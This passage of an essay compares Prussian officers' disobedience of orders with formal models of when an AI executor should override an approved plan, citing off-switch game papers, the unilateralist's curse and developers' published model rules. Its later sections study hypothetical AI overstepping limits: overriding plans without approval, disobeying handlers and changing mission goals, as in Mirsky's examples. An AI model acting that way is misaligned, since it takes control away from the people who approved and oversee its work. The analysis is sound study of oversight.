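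Daun stayed, and by the evening of the 19th he had closed the roads around Maxen. The next day his men attacked up icy slopes from several sides. They broke into the village that afternoon and took most of the Prussian guns. By nightfall Finck had fewer than 7,000 men fit to fight, three cannon and little ammunition. General Wunsch tried to slip out with the cavalry, but the Austrians insisted that the cavalry surrender with the rest, and Finck called him back. On 21 November about 13,000 Prussians, including nine generals, became prisoners. Finck did not know that a relief force had come within 15 kilometres.

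He had expected the Austrians to exchange the prisoners soon, so that the king would at least get his soldiers back. He wrote later that he could not have answered to God, the king and the whole world for sacrificing so many people without doing the king the least service. But there was no early exchange, and most of the men came home only after the war.

When Finck returned in 1763, Frederick wrote the charges himself. They culminated in the question of why Finck had not let himself be massacred with his whole corps. General Zieten's court could not settle every point, partly because the judges did not know the ground and the witnesses were unclear, but it sentenced Finck to a year in Spandau fortress and expelled him from the army. Two of his generals, Rebentisch and Gersdorff, also lost their commissions and went to prison, for one and two years respectively. The king confirmed all three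 sentences and gave Finck's regiment to Wunsch. Finck entered Danish service and died in 1766, aged 47.

According to von Salisch, Finck's failure to make an independent decision in a crisis, rather than the defeat, decided the case. The king had refused to discuss the order with him beforehand and then blamed him for not thinking for himself.

Finck was partly a victim of his own obedience, but he also made mistakes. On 19 November he wrote to the king that his position was a good one, that he did not expect an attack, and that he counted on help if one came. He no longer mentioned his doubts of six days earlier. Critics also blamed him for failing to hold a narrow pass through which Daun's attack came. The court could consider these mistakes, but it could not try the king for his part in them. Frederick's brother Heinrich blamed the king in private, comparing the affair to the fall of Phaethon,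 the boy in Greek myth who could not control the chariot of the sun.

### When obeying is no defence

The best argument for the verdict against Finck is that it took away the protection an officer can usually get by carrying out an order he doubts. Suppose a major has been ordered to hold a bridge but thinks he might save the ammunition wagons by marching to a ford. If he knows his colonel will punish him for losing the wagons even if he stays at the bridge, he has less to lose by leaving, and can give more thought to which course will save the ammunition.

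But the argument only works if the officer can get credit for leaving, and by preventing a disaster he also removes the best evidence that he was right to disobey. Suppose Finck had marched away from Maxen before Daun closed the roads. He could have pointed to the king's letters, which told him to let strong forces pass and advised against a general battle. But without a surrender, he could not have proved that he had prevented one. Frederick would have seen only a general who had abandoned his position just when the Austrians were supposed to be leaving.

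Severity can also keep bad news from a commander. Von Salisch notes that Frederick's generals feared his criticism and that this fear often inhibited them. A general who expects a rebuke for objecting and prison for failing may prefer to send reassuring reports, as Finck did the day before the attack.

Seven months later another general lost his corps after obeying an order he disliked. In June 1760 Fouqué left the town of Landshut in Silesia because he feared for two other places, and the Austrians took it. Frederick sharply ordered him to retake it. According to Carlyle, Fouqué was deeply hurt and vowed to obey this order and nothing else. He told his generals to hold out as long as possible and not to think of surrender in the open field. On 23 June, 31,000 Austrians attacked his 10,680 men and destroyed the corps. The fortress of Glatz, which Frederick had wanted to protect, fell a month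 later.

Frederick compared Fouqué to Leonidas at Thermopylae but disgraced Finck. Both had obeyed their orders and lost nearly everything, so obedience can't explain the difference. Fouqué had fought to the end, while Finck had negotiated. Von Salisch thinks Fouqué surely had Maxen in mind. If so, Finck's disgrace had taught him not to surrender, but it had not taught him to question an order that put his corps in danger.

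### The inquiries after 1806

The next major round of trials followed the defeats at Jena and Auerstedt, after which one Prussian fortress after another surrendered to Napoleon. On 1 December 1806, at Ortelsburg in East Prussia, Frederick William III issued a proclamation punishing the best-known offenders before anyone had investigated them. He condemned Colonel von Ingersleben, the commandant of Küstrin, to be shot. He added that anyone who gave up a fortress in future without defending it to the utmost would die "without mercy". Every officer had to make his own copy of the proclamation.

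A year later the king appointed a commission to investigate more thoroughly. According to the Prussian General Staff (Großer Generalstab) history of the inquiries, *1806. Das Preußische Offizierkorps und die Untersuchung der Kriegsereignisse* (1906), the commission never had more than ten members at a time and had produced over 600 volumes of files by 1812. It could find a surrender honourable, excuse it because of the circumstances, or call it a breach of duty and recommend a court martial. Meanwhile each regiment's officers set up a tribunal to examine one another's conduct in the war.

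| Place | What happened | Finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stettin | Surrendered to a cavalry detachment, with seven battalions and 100 guns on the walls | Breach of duty | Life imprisonment for two generals |
| Küstrin | Surrendered without resistance | Breach of duty | Death for Ingersleben, who had fled abroad |
| Spandau | Surrendered without serious resistance | Breach of duty | Death for the commandant, which the king reduced to imprisonment |
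| Hameln | Surrendered to a much weaker force without firing a shot | Breach of duty | Life imprisonment for two generals |
| Schweidnitz | Surrendered after four days of bombardment | Breach of duty | Death for two officers, which the king reduced to life imprisonment |
| Neisse | Held out for 98 days | Justified | None |
| Glatz | Agreed to surrender in four weeks if no help came | Justified | None |

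Most of the condemned men had failed in their standing duty to defend a fortress rather than defied a particular order. But some argued that surrendering had served the king's real interest, which is how an officer justifies departing from an order. Ingersleben had a letter from the king telling the fortress authorities to help themselves and decide "for the best of the country and the army". He took the best of the country to mean saving the town of Küstrin from fire, so he surrendered without a fight. General von Kleist, the governor of Magdeburg, wrote that a siege would have devastated fine and prosperous country and still ended in surrender.

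Ingersleben's reading shows how far an officer can stretch a vaguely worded purpose. The king was writing to a fortress in wartime, and if he had wanted it to surrender, he could have said so. Kleist's argument is harder to dismiss because he may have been right that Magdeburg would eventually fall, but he considered only the harm to the surrounding country and not what the king might gain while a siege occupied a French army.

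Kleist died in 1808, before a court could try him. The treasury then sued his heirs and the other fortress commanders for damages. The Geheimes Staatsarchiv Preußischer Kulturbesitz holds the file of the suit, *Prozeß des Fiskus gegen die Erben des Generals von Kleist*.

The commission disagreed about Count Götzen's conduct at Glatz. In June 1807 he agreed with Napoleon's brother Jérôme to hand over the fortress in four weeks unless help arrived, hoping that Austria would enter the war in the meantime. Major Pullet, a member of the commission, objected that Glatz was in excellent condition to resist, and that most of the other commandants had given similar political reasons. The majority replied that Götzen was not an ordinary commandant, "to whom all political views are forbidden", but governor-general of Silesia with wide powers from the king. The king had also agreed earlier that Götzen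 might sacrifice a fortress in return for some advantage. Frederick William accepted the majority's view. The majority had the better argument about Götzen's authority, but Pullet may well have been right that Götzen could have held out longer.

The commission also rejected waiting for orders as an excuse. Duke Eugen of Württemberg had stayed at Halle with the reserve after the main army's defeat, partly to wait for instructions. The commission answered that he knew about the defeat and could hardly have expected instructions. It recommended that he go unpunished but never command a corps again. The king let the matter drop.

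Rank helped other officers too. At Erfurt the Prince of Orange, a close relation of the royal house, surrendered the town and some 10,000 men. The commission stopped investigating him out of what it called "our reverence for the throne". The commandant of the citadel, a major whom the prince's presence had overawed, lost his post. The Großer Generalstab wrote its history to defend the officer corps of 1806. It praises the commission's unbending justice, but the same book includes the Erfurt file, which is evidence against that claim.

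The king reduced almost all the sentences. He confirmed only one death sentence against a living man, Ingersleben, who was out of reach. After the peace of 1814, the king pardoned the men he had punished and closed the remaining cases.

### Steinmetz loses his army

General Steinmetz never faced a court. His march on Spicheren on 6 August 1870 upset Moltke's plan, but it ended in a victory, and he kept his command. Twelve days later, at Gravelotte, he sent infantry, guns and cavalry through a deep ravine against strong French positions, with heavy losses. The king then put him under Prince Friedrich Karl for the siege of Metz. Steinmetz resented this, quarrelled with the prince, and lost his command in September. The king made him governor-general at Posen, far from the fighting, and promoted him to field marshal the following April.

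Steinmetz lost his command without any charge or finding against him. This spared a 73-year-old hero of the war of 1866 public disgrace and quickly removed a commander whom Moltke could not control. But other officers could not tell whether he had lost his army for disobeying at Spicheren, for wasting lives at Gravelotte, or for being rude to the king's nephew.

### Disobedience in German law

The military penal code of 1872 made no exception for officers who disobeyed an order because they believed it was wrong. Under section 92, a soldier committed an offence if he failed to carry out an order, exceeded it, or altered it on his own authority. The normal punishment was arrest, but section 93 allowed a much heavier one if the disobedience caused considerable harm. If two majors made the same decision with the same knowledge, and only one lost his wagons to the enemy, he could therefore face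 a longer sentence than the other.

This seems to conflict with the 1906 regulations, which made it a duty to alter orders under certain conditions. A court could have reconciled the two by holding that an officer who met those conditions acted on the king's authority rather than his own. An officer who misjudged them would still have been at risk of punishment.

Under section 47 of the military penal code, if a soldier broke the criminal law by obeying an order, only the superior was responsible, unless the soldier had gone beyond the order or had known that it aimed at a crime. In 1921 the German supreme court in Leipzig applied the section to two attacks on hospital ships. It acquitted a submarine commander who had sunk the *Dover Castle* on Admiralty orders that he believed to be lawful. But it convicted two officers who had helped their commander fire on the lifeboats of the *Llandovery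 Castle*, because any sailor knew that killing shipwrecked people was a crime.

West Germany's Soldiers Act of 1956 went further than section 47, which had only made some soldiers punishable for obeying orders. Section 11 of the Act requires a soldier to carry out orders fully, conscientiously and without delay. Ignoring an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose does not count as disobedience, and a soldier must not carry out an order that would make him commit a crime. If he does so anyway, he is guilty if he recognized the crime or if it was obvious in the circumstances he knew.

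Section 11 protects a soldier who declines to act, as Saldern did, but gives him no general right to carry out a better plan of his own. The major at the ford therefore still has to rely on military doctrine.

Major Florian Pfaff tested how far the protection for refusing orders goes. In 2003 he was working on a software project for the German armed forces. He believed the American-led invasion of Iraq was illegal and asked whether his work might support it. When his superior could not rule that out, Pfaff refused to continue. A military disciplinary court demoted him to captain.

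In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. It had serious doubts about the legality of the war and of Germany's support for it, but based the acquittal on the freedom of conscience in the German constitution. The court held that a soldier owes "thinking" obedience, not unconditional obedience. If he seriously and credibly objects on grounds of conscience, his superiors must look for other work he can do.

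This alarmed many officers, because a court cannot easily check a soldier's conscience, and an army could hardly function if soldiers invoked it often. The court addressed the problem by requiring a serious moral decision; disagreement with a policy was not enough. Pfaff's refusal was also easy to accommodate. Like Saldern, he refused openly and did not interfere with the work, and no one's life depended on his doing it that day.

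### The cases side by side

| Year | Officer | Act | Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1675 | Homburg | Attacked too early (probably legend) | Victory | Forgiveness; a death sentence only in Kleist's play |
| 1758 | Seydlitz | Refused to charge at once (unproven) | Successful charge | Continued favour |
| 1758 | Marschall | Waited for orders | Another general led his cavalry forward | Rebuke; left the army |
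| 1759 | Finck | Obeyed after raising difficulties | Corps captured | Prison and dismissal |
| 1760 | Fouqué | Obeyed an order he disliked | Corps destroyed | Royal praise |
| 1761 | Saldern | Refused to plunder | Someone else did it | Left the army; later recall and promotion |
| 1806 | Louis Ferdinand | Attacked without permission | Defeat and death | No finding |
| 1806 | Ingersleben | Surrendered Küstrin "for the best of the country" | Fortress lost | Death sentence; fled |
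| 1807 | Götzen | Agreed to a delayed surrender of Glatz | Peace came first | Cleared |
| 1812 | Yorck | Made his corps neutral | King later joined Russia | Dismissal, then acquittal |
| 1864 | Friedrich Karl | Attacked early at Missunde | Failed assault | Praise from the General Staff |
| 1866 | Alvensleben | Marched without orders | Helped to prevent a defeat | Pour le Mérite |
| 1870 | Steinmetz | Upset the plan at Spicheren | Costly victory | Later removal, then promotion |
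| 1919 | Below | Proposed a revolt | Hindenburg refused | Removal |
| 1938 | Beck | Warned against war, then resigned | War came a year later | End of his career |
| 2003 | Pfaff | Refused on grounds of conscience | Left the project | Demotion, then acquittal |

An officer's fate depended heavily on what his superior needed afterwards and on who his relatives were, so the claim that an officer answers for departing from an order is only partly true. Marschall and Finck lost their careers although they had disobeyed nobody. Friedrich Karl attacked early, failed and won praise. A change of alliance decided Yorck's case, and he could not have counted on it when he signed.

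The successes in the table can't show how often disobedience succeeded, because writers remember some outcomes much better than others. Suppose 100 majors leave their bridges for the ford and 30 arrive in time. If regimental historians record one success in three but only one failure in 35, later readers will know of ten successes and two failures. They will think the majors were right 83 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent. Nobody can correct this error without knowing how many cases the historians left out.

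The files on 1806 have the opposite bias, because the commission was looking for failure. Its regimental tribunals examined an officer corps of about 7,000 men, which is closer to a complete count than anything else in Prussian history. But they mainly asked how each man had been captured and whether he had tried to rejoin the army. They did not count how often he had departed from orders or obeyed bad ones.

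The acts in the table are also too different to add together. Saldern's refusal did not need to succeed at anything, and it is unclear what success would have meant for Below.

### What the punishments achieved

Prussian kings punished officers partly to frighten the others, with mixed results. In November 1806 Frederick William told the commandants of the Silesian fortresses to defend them to the utmost or lose their heads. Neisse, Kosel and Glatz then held out for months. But Breslau and Schweidnitz, whose commandants had received the same threat, fell in January and February, Breslau after a defence the commission thought inadequate. The Großer Generalstab credits the king's order and his proclamation with making commandants' duties clear again. The threat was not the only cause, because the commandants had also had time to recover from the shock of Jena.

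The prospect of punishment also discourages an officer who is unsure of himself. If he minds disgrace four times as much as he values praise, he will depart from an order only when he thinks he has more than an 80 percent chance of success. This is useful if officers judge their chances well, but it favours confident officers such as Steinmetz, who may not be the most accurate judges. A prince or a royal favourite also has less to fear, so he can act on a weaker case than an ordinary major.

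The person a court blamed was not always the one most at fault. Both the king and Finck had made mistakes at Maxen, but by convicting Finck the court gave the army an explanation for the defeat that left out the king's mistakes. The suit against Kleist's heirs had a different aim, because Kleist was dead and the suit could at most recover money.

The trials worked less well as lessons. The public hardly noticed the commission's work, and the Großer Generalstab admits that by 1906 even the army had largely forgotten it. Officers who did remember it could have drawn contradictory conclusions. In Götzen's case, the commission had held that an ordinary commandant must not have any political views. The commission disbanded in the summer of 1812. That December Yorck, who lacked powers like Götzen's, took his corps out of a war his king was still fighting, and within three months another commission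 had cleared him.

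## Models of when an executor should override a plan

We can calculate how often an officer who departs from his orders would have to be right for a sensible superior to allow it, although we can't determine from the Prussian record how often he will be right. Researchers have made such calculations for machines since 2016. Their models also include the option of asking first, which the major at the bridge did not have.

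An AI executor is an AI system that carries out a plan a person has approved. The plan consists of the authorized steps and any reasons the person gave for them. It may also include checkpoints, like the one the Prince of Homburg ignored. An executor overrides the plan if it replaces a step with a different action without new approval.

Suppose a manager approves a plan to move her company's customer records to a new server over a weekend. The last step is to shut down the old server at 2 a.m. on Sunday. At 1 a.m., the executor discovers that a billing program is still sending invoices to the old server. Sunday's invoices will be lost unless the executor overrides the plan and leaves the old server running until Monday.

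### The argument from inferred intent

The case for overriding the plan rests on inferred intent, the executor's estimate of what the manager would want if she knew what it knows. She approved the shutdown because she thought nobody was using the old server. If she had known about the billing program, she would have wanted the server left on. The executor's job is to get her what she wants, so on this argument it should leave the server on. The major could defend his march to the ford in the same way, and the 1906 regulations would support him.

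The weak point is the claim about what the manager would have wanted. The executor knows something she doesn't, but it may not know all her reasons. Perhaps she chose two o'clock because criminals have started to exploit a security hole in the old server. She may even know about the invoices and have decided that losing them is the lesser evil. The executor has to guess, and it will sometimes be wrong.

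### How good the guess has to be

Suppose that, compared with following the plan, a correct override gains 10 and a wrong one loses 40. If the executor has a chance q of being right, an override is worth 10q − 40(1 − q), or 50q − 40, on average. This is positive only if q is above 0.8. More generally, q must exceed the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If a wrong override could lose 990 instead of 40, the executor would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time.

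At q = 0.9, an override is worth 5 on average. But the executor could telephone the manager instead. If she answers correctly, the company gains 10 in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth she tells the executor to stick to the plan. Asking is therefore worth 9 minus any losses it causes, including harm from the delay. It is better than overriding if those losses are less than 4.

| Chance of being right | Value of overriding | Value of asking, before its cost | Highest cost at which asking is still best |
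|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −5 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

Asking is most useful at 0.8, where overriding the plan and following it are equally good. An executor that is almost certain gains little from asking.

This is a problem if the executor is overconfident. Suppose it believes it is right 90 percent of the time but is right only 70 percent of the time. It expects to gain 5 from each override but loses 5 on average. If asking reduces the payoff by 5, the executor will calculate that asking is worth 4 and overriding is worth 5, so it won't ask. At its true accuracy, asking would have gained 2 on average.

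The manager would have caught most of these mistakes, but the executor trusts its own judgment too much to consult her. A checkpoint before the shutdown would prevent this by requiring the executor to ask her, however sure it was.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. They wanted to know when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, but the game also describes an override if we replace "switched off" with "sticks to the plan".

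The robot's action has a value to the person, U, which may be negative. If the robot acts at once, it gets the average of U over the cases it thinks possible. If it does nothing, it gets zero. If it waits, and the person is rational and knows U, she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the robot gets the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This can't be lower than zero or the average of U, so waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

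*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a robot assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the robot is much more confident that the booking is good for Alice, and asking is only slightly better than booking at once, at 40.5 against 40.

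The proof assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that Alice knows what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate how the second assumption can fail with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer him an off switch. To study people who err, they suppose that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is σ² × s − |μ| × c, where c is the chance that Alice reverses what the robot would have done, and s measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and Alice's decisions are more sensible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of human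 error.

Alice may give the wrong answer because she misspeaks or is fooling herself. Neth shows that, in the version where the robot is confident, asking her is worse than booking at once if she errs more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

That figure depends heavily on the stakes in his example. Alice loses only 5 on average from a hotel she dislikes, while a mistaken refusal loses her a stay worth 45. In the manager's case, by contrast, a wrong override loses four times what a correct one gains. With q at 0.9 and a free telephone call, the manager could answer wrongly up to about 31 percent of the time before the executor did better by overriding.

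Neth's more general objection is harder to answer. The game was attractive because designers would not have to describe human preferences exactly, since an uncertain robot would ask. But once people can err, whether the robot asks depends on its starting beliefs, which designers may find just as hard to get right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though the proof does not show that uncertainty is enough.

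Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If a robot is an ordinary maximizer of expected value, it can't expect to do worse by hearing Alice's answer before deciding for itself. But it may still book the hotel when she objects, so a checkpoint protects the manager only if the executor has to do what the manager says.

### Learning what a person wants from her orders

If people make mistakes, a machine that understands them well might serve them better than one that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. A robot that always obeys can do no better than her orders. Another robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she cares about, then does what seems best by that estimate. If she has asked for a morning flight nineteen times and now asks for one at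 nine in the evening, it may treat the new order as a likely mistake.

They prove that the best robot of this second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if she always gives the best one. In their simulations, a robot that learned in this way gained more and obeyed less over time, until it followed her orders only when they were right.

The proof assumes that the robot knows what she might care about, though not necessarily how much she cares about each thing. In the main simulations, every action had ten features that mattered to her. When the robot's model left some of them out, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model included extra features that didn't matter, the robot obeyed more and still did better than a blindly obedient one. An executor that thinks about invoices and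 downtime but not security can't consider the manager's real reason for choosing two o'clock, so it sees her deadline as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. With one common method of estimation, a robot that has the right list of features should nearly always agree with a person's first order. They therefore have the robot obey ten orders and check whether it would have obeyed each one if it had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. They conclude that, for now, designers should make sure that robots "err on the side of obedience".

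These results apply less well to an approved plan than to a stream of small orders. The robot learns by seeing the same person choose many times, but a company moves its customer records perhaps once in ten years. A plan that someone has thought about for a week is also less likely to be a slip than an order given in passing.

### When the executor knows something the person doesn't

Milli's robot gains from correcting the person's mistakes, whereas the argument from inferred intent is about information the person lacks. The original off-switch game does not model this lack of information, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) does. In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations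 are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, with a payoff of −1, but code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, with a payoff of −5.

If the AI always asks and can't tell the person which code it has, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average result of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So it can be best for an AI to act without asking some of the time, even when the person is perfectly rational and asking has no penalty.

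This is the best support in these models for letting an executor override, but it depends on the AI being unable to explain itself. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the matching combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. An executor working on servers can usually pass on what it has observed in a sentence, such as "The billing program is still using the old server."

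Their other results show that how often the AI asks is not a reliable measure of how good an arrangement is. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. If she can see the whole number, the AI should ask less, and the average result improves from 1 to 1.33. A short message from the AI can also reduce how often it should ask. These results assume that the person and the AI have settled on the best joint policy, which they may not manage in practice.

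*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the choice as one that is made repeatedly and carries a penalty. At each step the AI either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or checks. In a simulated maze with patches of lava, the two sides learned to avoid every patch while intervening at about 28 percent of the steps. In a second set of tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the best policy was to ask only at the risky steps, rather than always or never. A language model played the person in this second set, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired manager would behave.

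Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that benefits from acting instead of asking can't make the person worse off by doing so. In their experiments the AI and the person receive the same reward, so the result is true almost by definition, but it is hard to give an AI a reward that really is the person's.

Asking also fails if the person doesn't take the question seriously. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator on the floor can't see. The move is worth 430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that something is wrong, so she values the move at 49 on average and would approve it even if the robot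 asked. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, so the robot has no reason to ask, and it brings down the stack.

The outcome changes if the manager and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The manager then treats the question as a warning and stops the move. An executor that asked about every trivial step would undermine this, because the manager would learn to approve without reading. Tong's robot can only act or ask, but a real one could often leave the item on the shelf, as Saldern left the furniture at Hubertusburg.

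### Ten executors instead of one

A company may have many executors working on the same plan, and any of them might be able to change a shared step. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this is dangerous even if every executor means well. Suppose that leaving the old server on would be a mistake. If each of N executors has a chance p of wrongly deciding to do it, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten executors and a 5 percent chance each, the chance is 40 percent. To reduce it to 5 percent, each executor's chance of error would have to be about 0.5 percent.

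Frederick faced a version of this problem when he tried to stop the wings of his army from advancing on their own. The general who most overrated his chances would move first and commit the others to the attack.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way is to require a higher estimated value before acting as the group grows. In their standard example, a lone agent could act if the action seems to be worth anything above zero. With two agents, each should act only if it seems to be worth at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. The group can also vote, follow an existing institution, or let one member decide. For the server, the company could name one person who may change the shutdown time.

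Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against them, since mavericks have often been responsible for progress. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case on this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people may remember the successes better, as they have with disobedient officers. They add that scholars in the past may have been too deferential, so that some excess of independence did good. Neither point is much help in judging a group of executors that can each take the same action alone.

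The figure of 40 percent assumes independent errors, but ten copies of one model reading the same files may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all ten err together 5 percent of the time and none errs otherwise. There is still an average of one wrong override for every two plans, but the wrong overrides come ten at a time. This is better if a single override is enough to ruin the plan. It is much worse if the ten copies work for ten hospitals that expect to help each other in an emergency.

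Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. If two executors each err 5 percent of the time and both must agree before overriding, they will wrongly override once in 400 cases when their errors are independent, but once in 20 when they are copies that always err together.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen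 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident errors, though on only 46 questions.

All three used tests with right answers, and two models may disagree more about what a manager wants than about Colombian law. Still, a company that adds a second model as a check shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will be wrong.

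### Where the numbers would come from

Given the payoffs and probabilities, these models can show whether to override the plan, ask or follow it, and how much the answer changes if one of the numbers is wrong. The models don't provide those numbers, and the hardest to get is q, how often the manager would have agreed with the executor. The company learns this only if the executor asks her. If the executor overrides the plan and nothing goes wrong, nobody may ever find out whether she would have approved.

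Even a good record may not show that the executor is right often enough to override. If the executor has asked a hundred times and the manager has agreed 85 times, the executor's true rate of being right could reasonably be anywhere from about 77 to 91 percent, so it may be below the 80 percent it needs. The next case may also be unlike the first hundred, particularly if the executor wants to override because something unusual has happened.

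The loss of 40 partly reflects a judgement about how bad different kinds of harm are, which the company has to make before setting a threshold. The loss from asking is easier to measure, and the company can reduce it by keeping someone on call.

The models also assume that the executor has the authority to make the decision. Yorck guessed correctly which side his king would eventually choose, but the choice still belonged to the king. An executor that could predict almost perfectly which hosting company the manager would pick would still have no authority to sign the contract.

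## Written rules, tests and incidents involving AI executors

Companies that train AI models now publish rules on when a model should follow, question or decline an instruction. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. Both address what an executor should do when a manager's plan stops serving its purpose.

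### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to consider more than the literal wording of a request. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the aim behind them. OpenAI expects its models to fill in the details of a loosely worded task "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This gives the model some freedom in how it carries out a task. If the manager writes only "move the customer records this weekend", the executor can decide which files to copy first.

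OpenAI added a rule against overstepping to its Model Spec in September 2025, after its models had begun to take actions as well as answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model may act only within a "scope of autonomy" that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, like a consultant working under a contract. The agreement covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The model should also prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since, most recently in August 2026, without announcing a change to these principles.

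People can disagree about what someone has implicitly agreed to. The manager never agreed that the executor could keep the old server running until Monday, but she would probably accept that it could wait an hour for her answer. But the October 2025 update lets a model give some authority to a tool's output if that fits the user's intent. A note on the old server that reads "do not switch off before the invoice run" might therefore have some authority, though the executor would have to consider who wrote it.

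Anthropic does not want Claude to stop for every doubt during a long task. Claude can send a question and continue other work while it waits. It should be more careful before a destructive step, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. In the server example, the executor reaches that point just before two o'clock.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat refusal differently. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into one of several categories, such as help with a violent act, that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Anthropic lets Claude decline work it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector, provided it refuses openly and aims to avoid taking part rather than to steer the outcome. Saldern refused in much the same way in Leipzig. Claude may also suggest another way to reach the user's goal, but it should not do something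 different from what the user asked unless the user tells it to.

These rules leave out almost all of the duty at the centre of the 1906 regulations. Under them, the major could decline to hold the bridge and could recommend the ford, but he could not sign a truce, or march to the ford without the colonel's approval. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing objectives of their own, and Anthropic tells Claude, at least for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

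The Prussian army considered inaction worse than a wrong choice for captains who often could not reach their colonel, but an AI executor can usually send a message. Copies of it may also be working for thousands of managers at once, so a tendency to override instructions too readily would do far more damage than one rash captain. These are good reasons to hold AI executors to a stricter rule. The rule helps least when nobody answers and waiting also does harm. In the server example, the executor would need to know beforehand whether the manager would rather lose invoices or leave a security hole open.

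Both documents describe the behavior the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

### Mirsky's case for disobedient machines

The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky thinks designers have made machines too obedient. Mirsky's paper *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* is a proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show how often a disobedient machine would be right. Its main example is a guide dog that refuses its handler's order to step into the road when a car is coming.

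Mirsky describes five steps for a machine that works this way. It keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out the handler's current goal, and then how the handler plans to reach it. It checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command. A robot guide might notice that a harmless left turn leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and propose a different route before they reach it, leaving the decision to the handler.

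The paper also sorts disobedience into six levels of autonomy, and some of the examples go much further than the dog. A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. A warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At the top level, a farm-management system replants the farm with a crop outside the system's original mission. The robot resembles the major marching to the ford, while the farm system is closer to Yorck because it changes the goal. The grammar checker is the least convincing example. It may be better at grammar than the lawyer, but the lawyer may have wanted the odd wording for a legal reason.

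The guide dog is an unusually favourable case for disobedience. The dog can see a car that its handler can't, the danger is immediate, and the dog doesn't need to know why the handler wants to cross. Stopping also does little harm, since the handler can repeat the command once the car has passed. An AI executor shutting down a server has few of these advantages.

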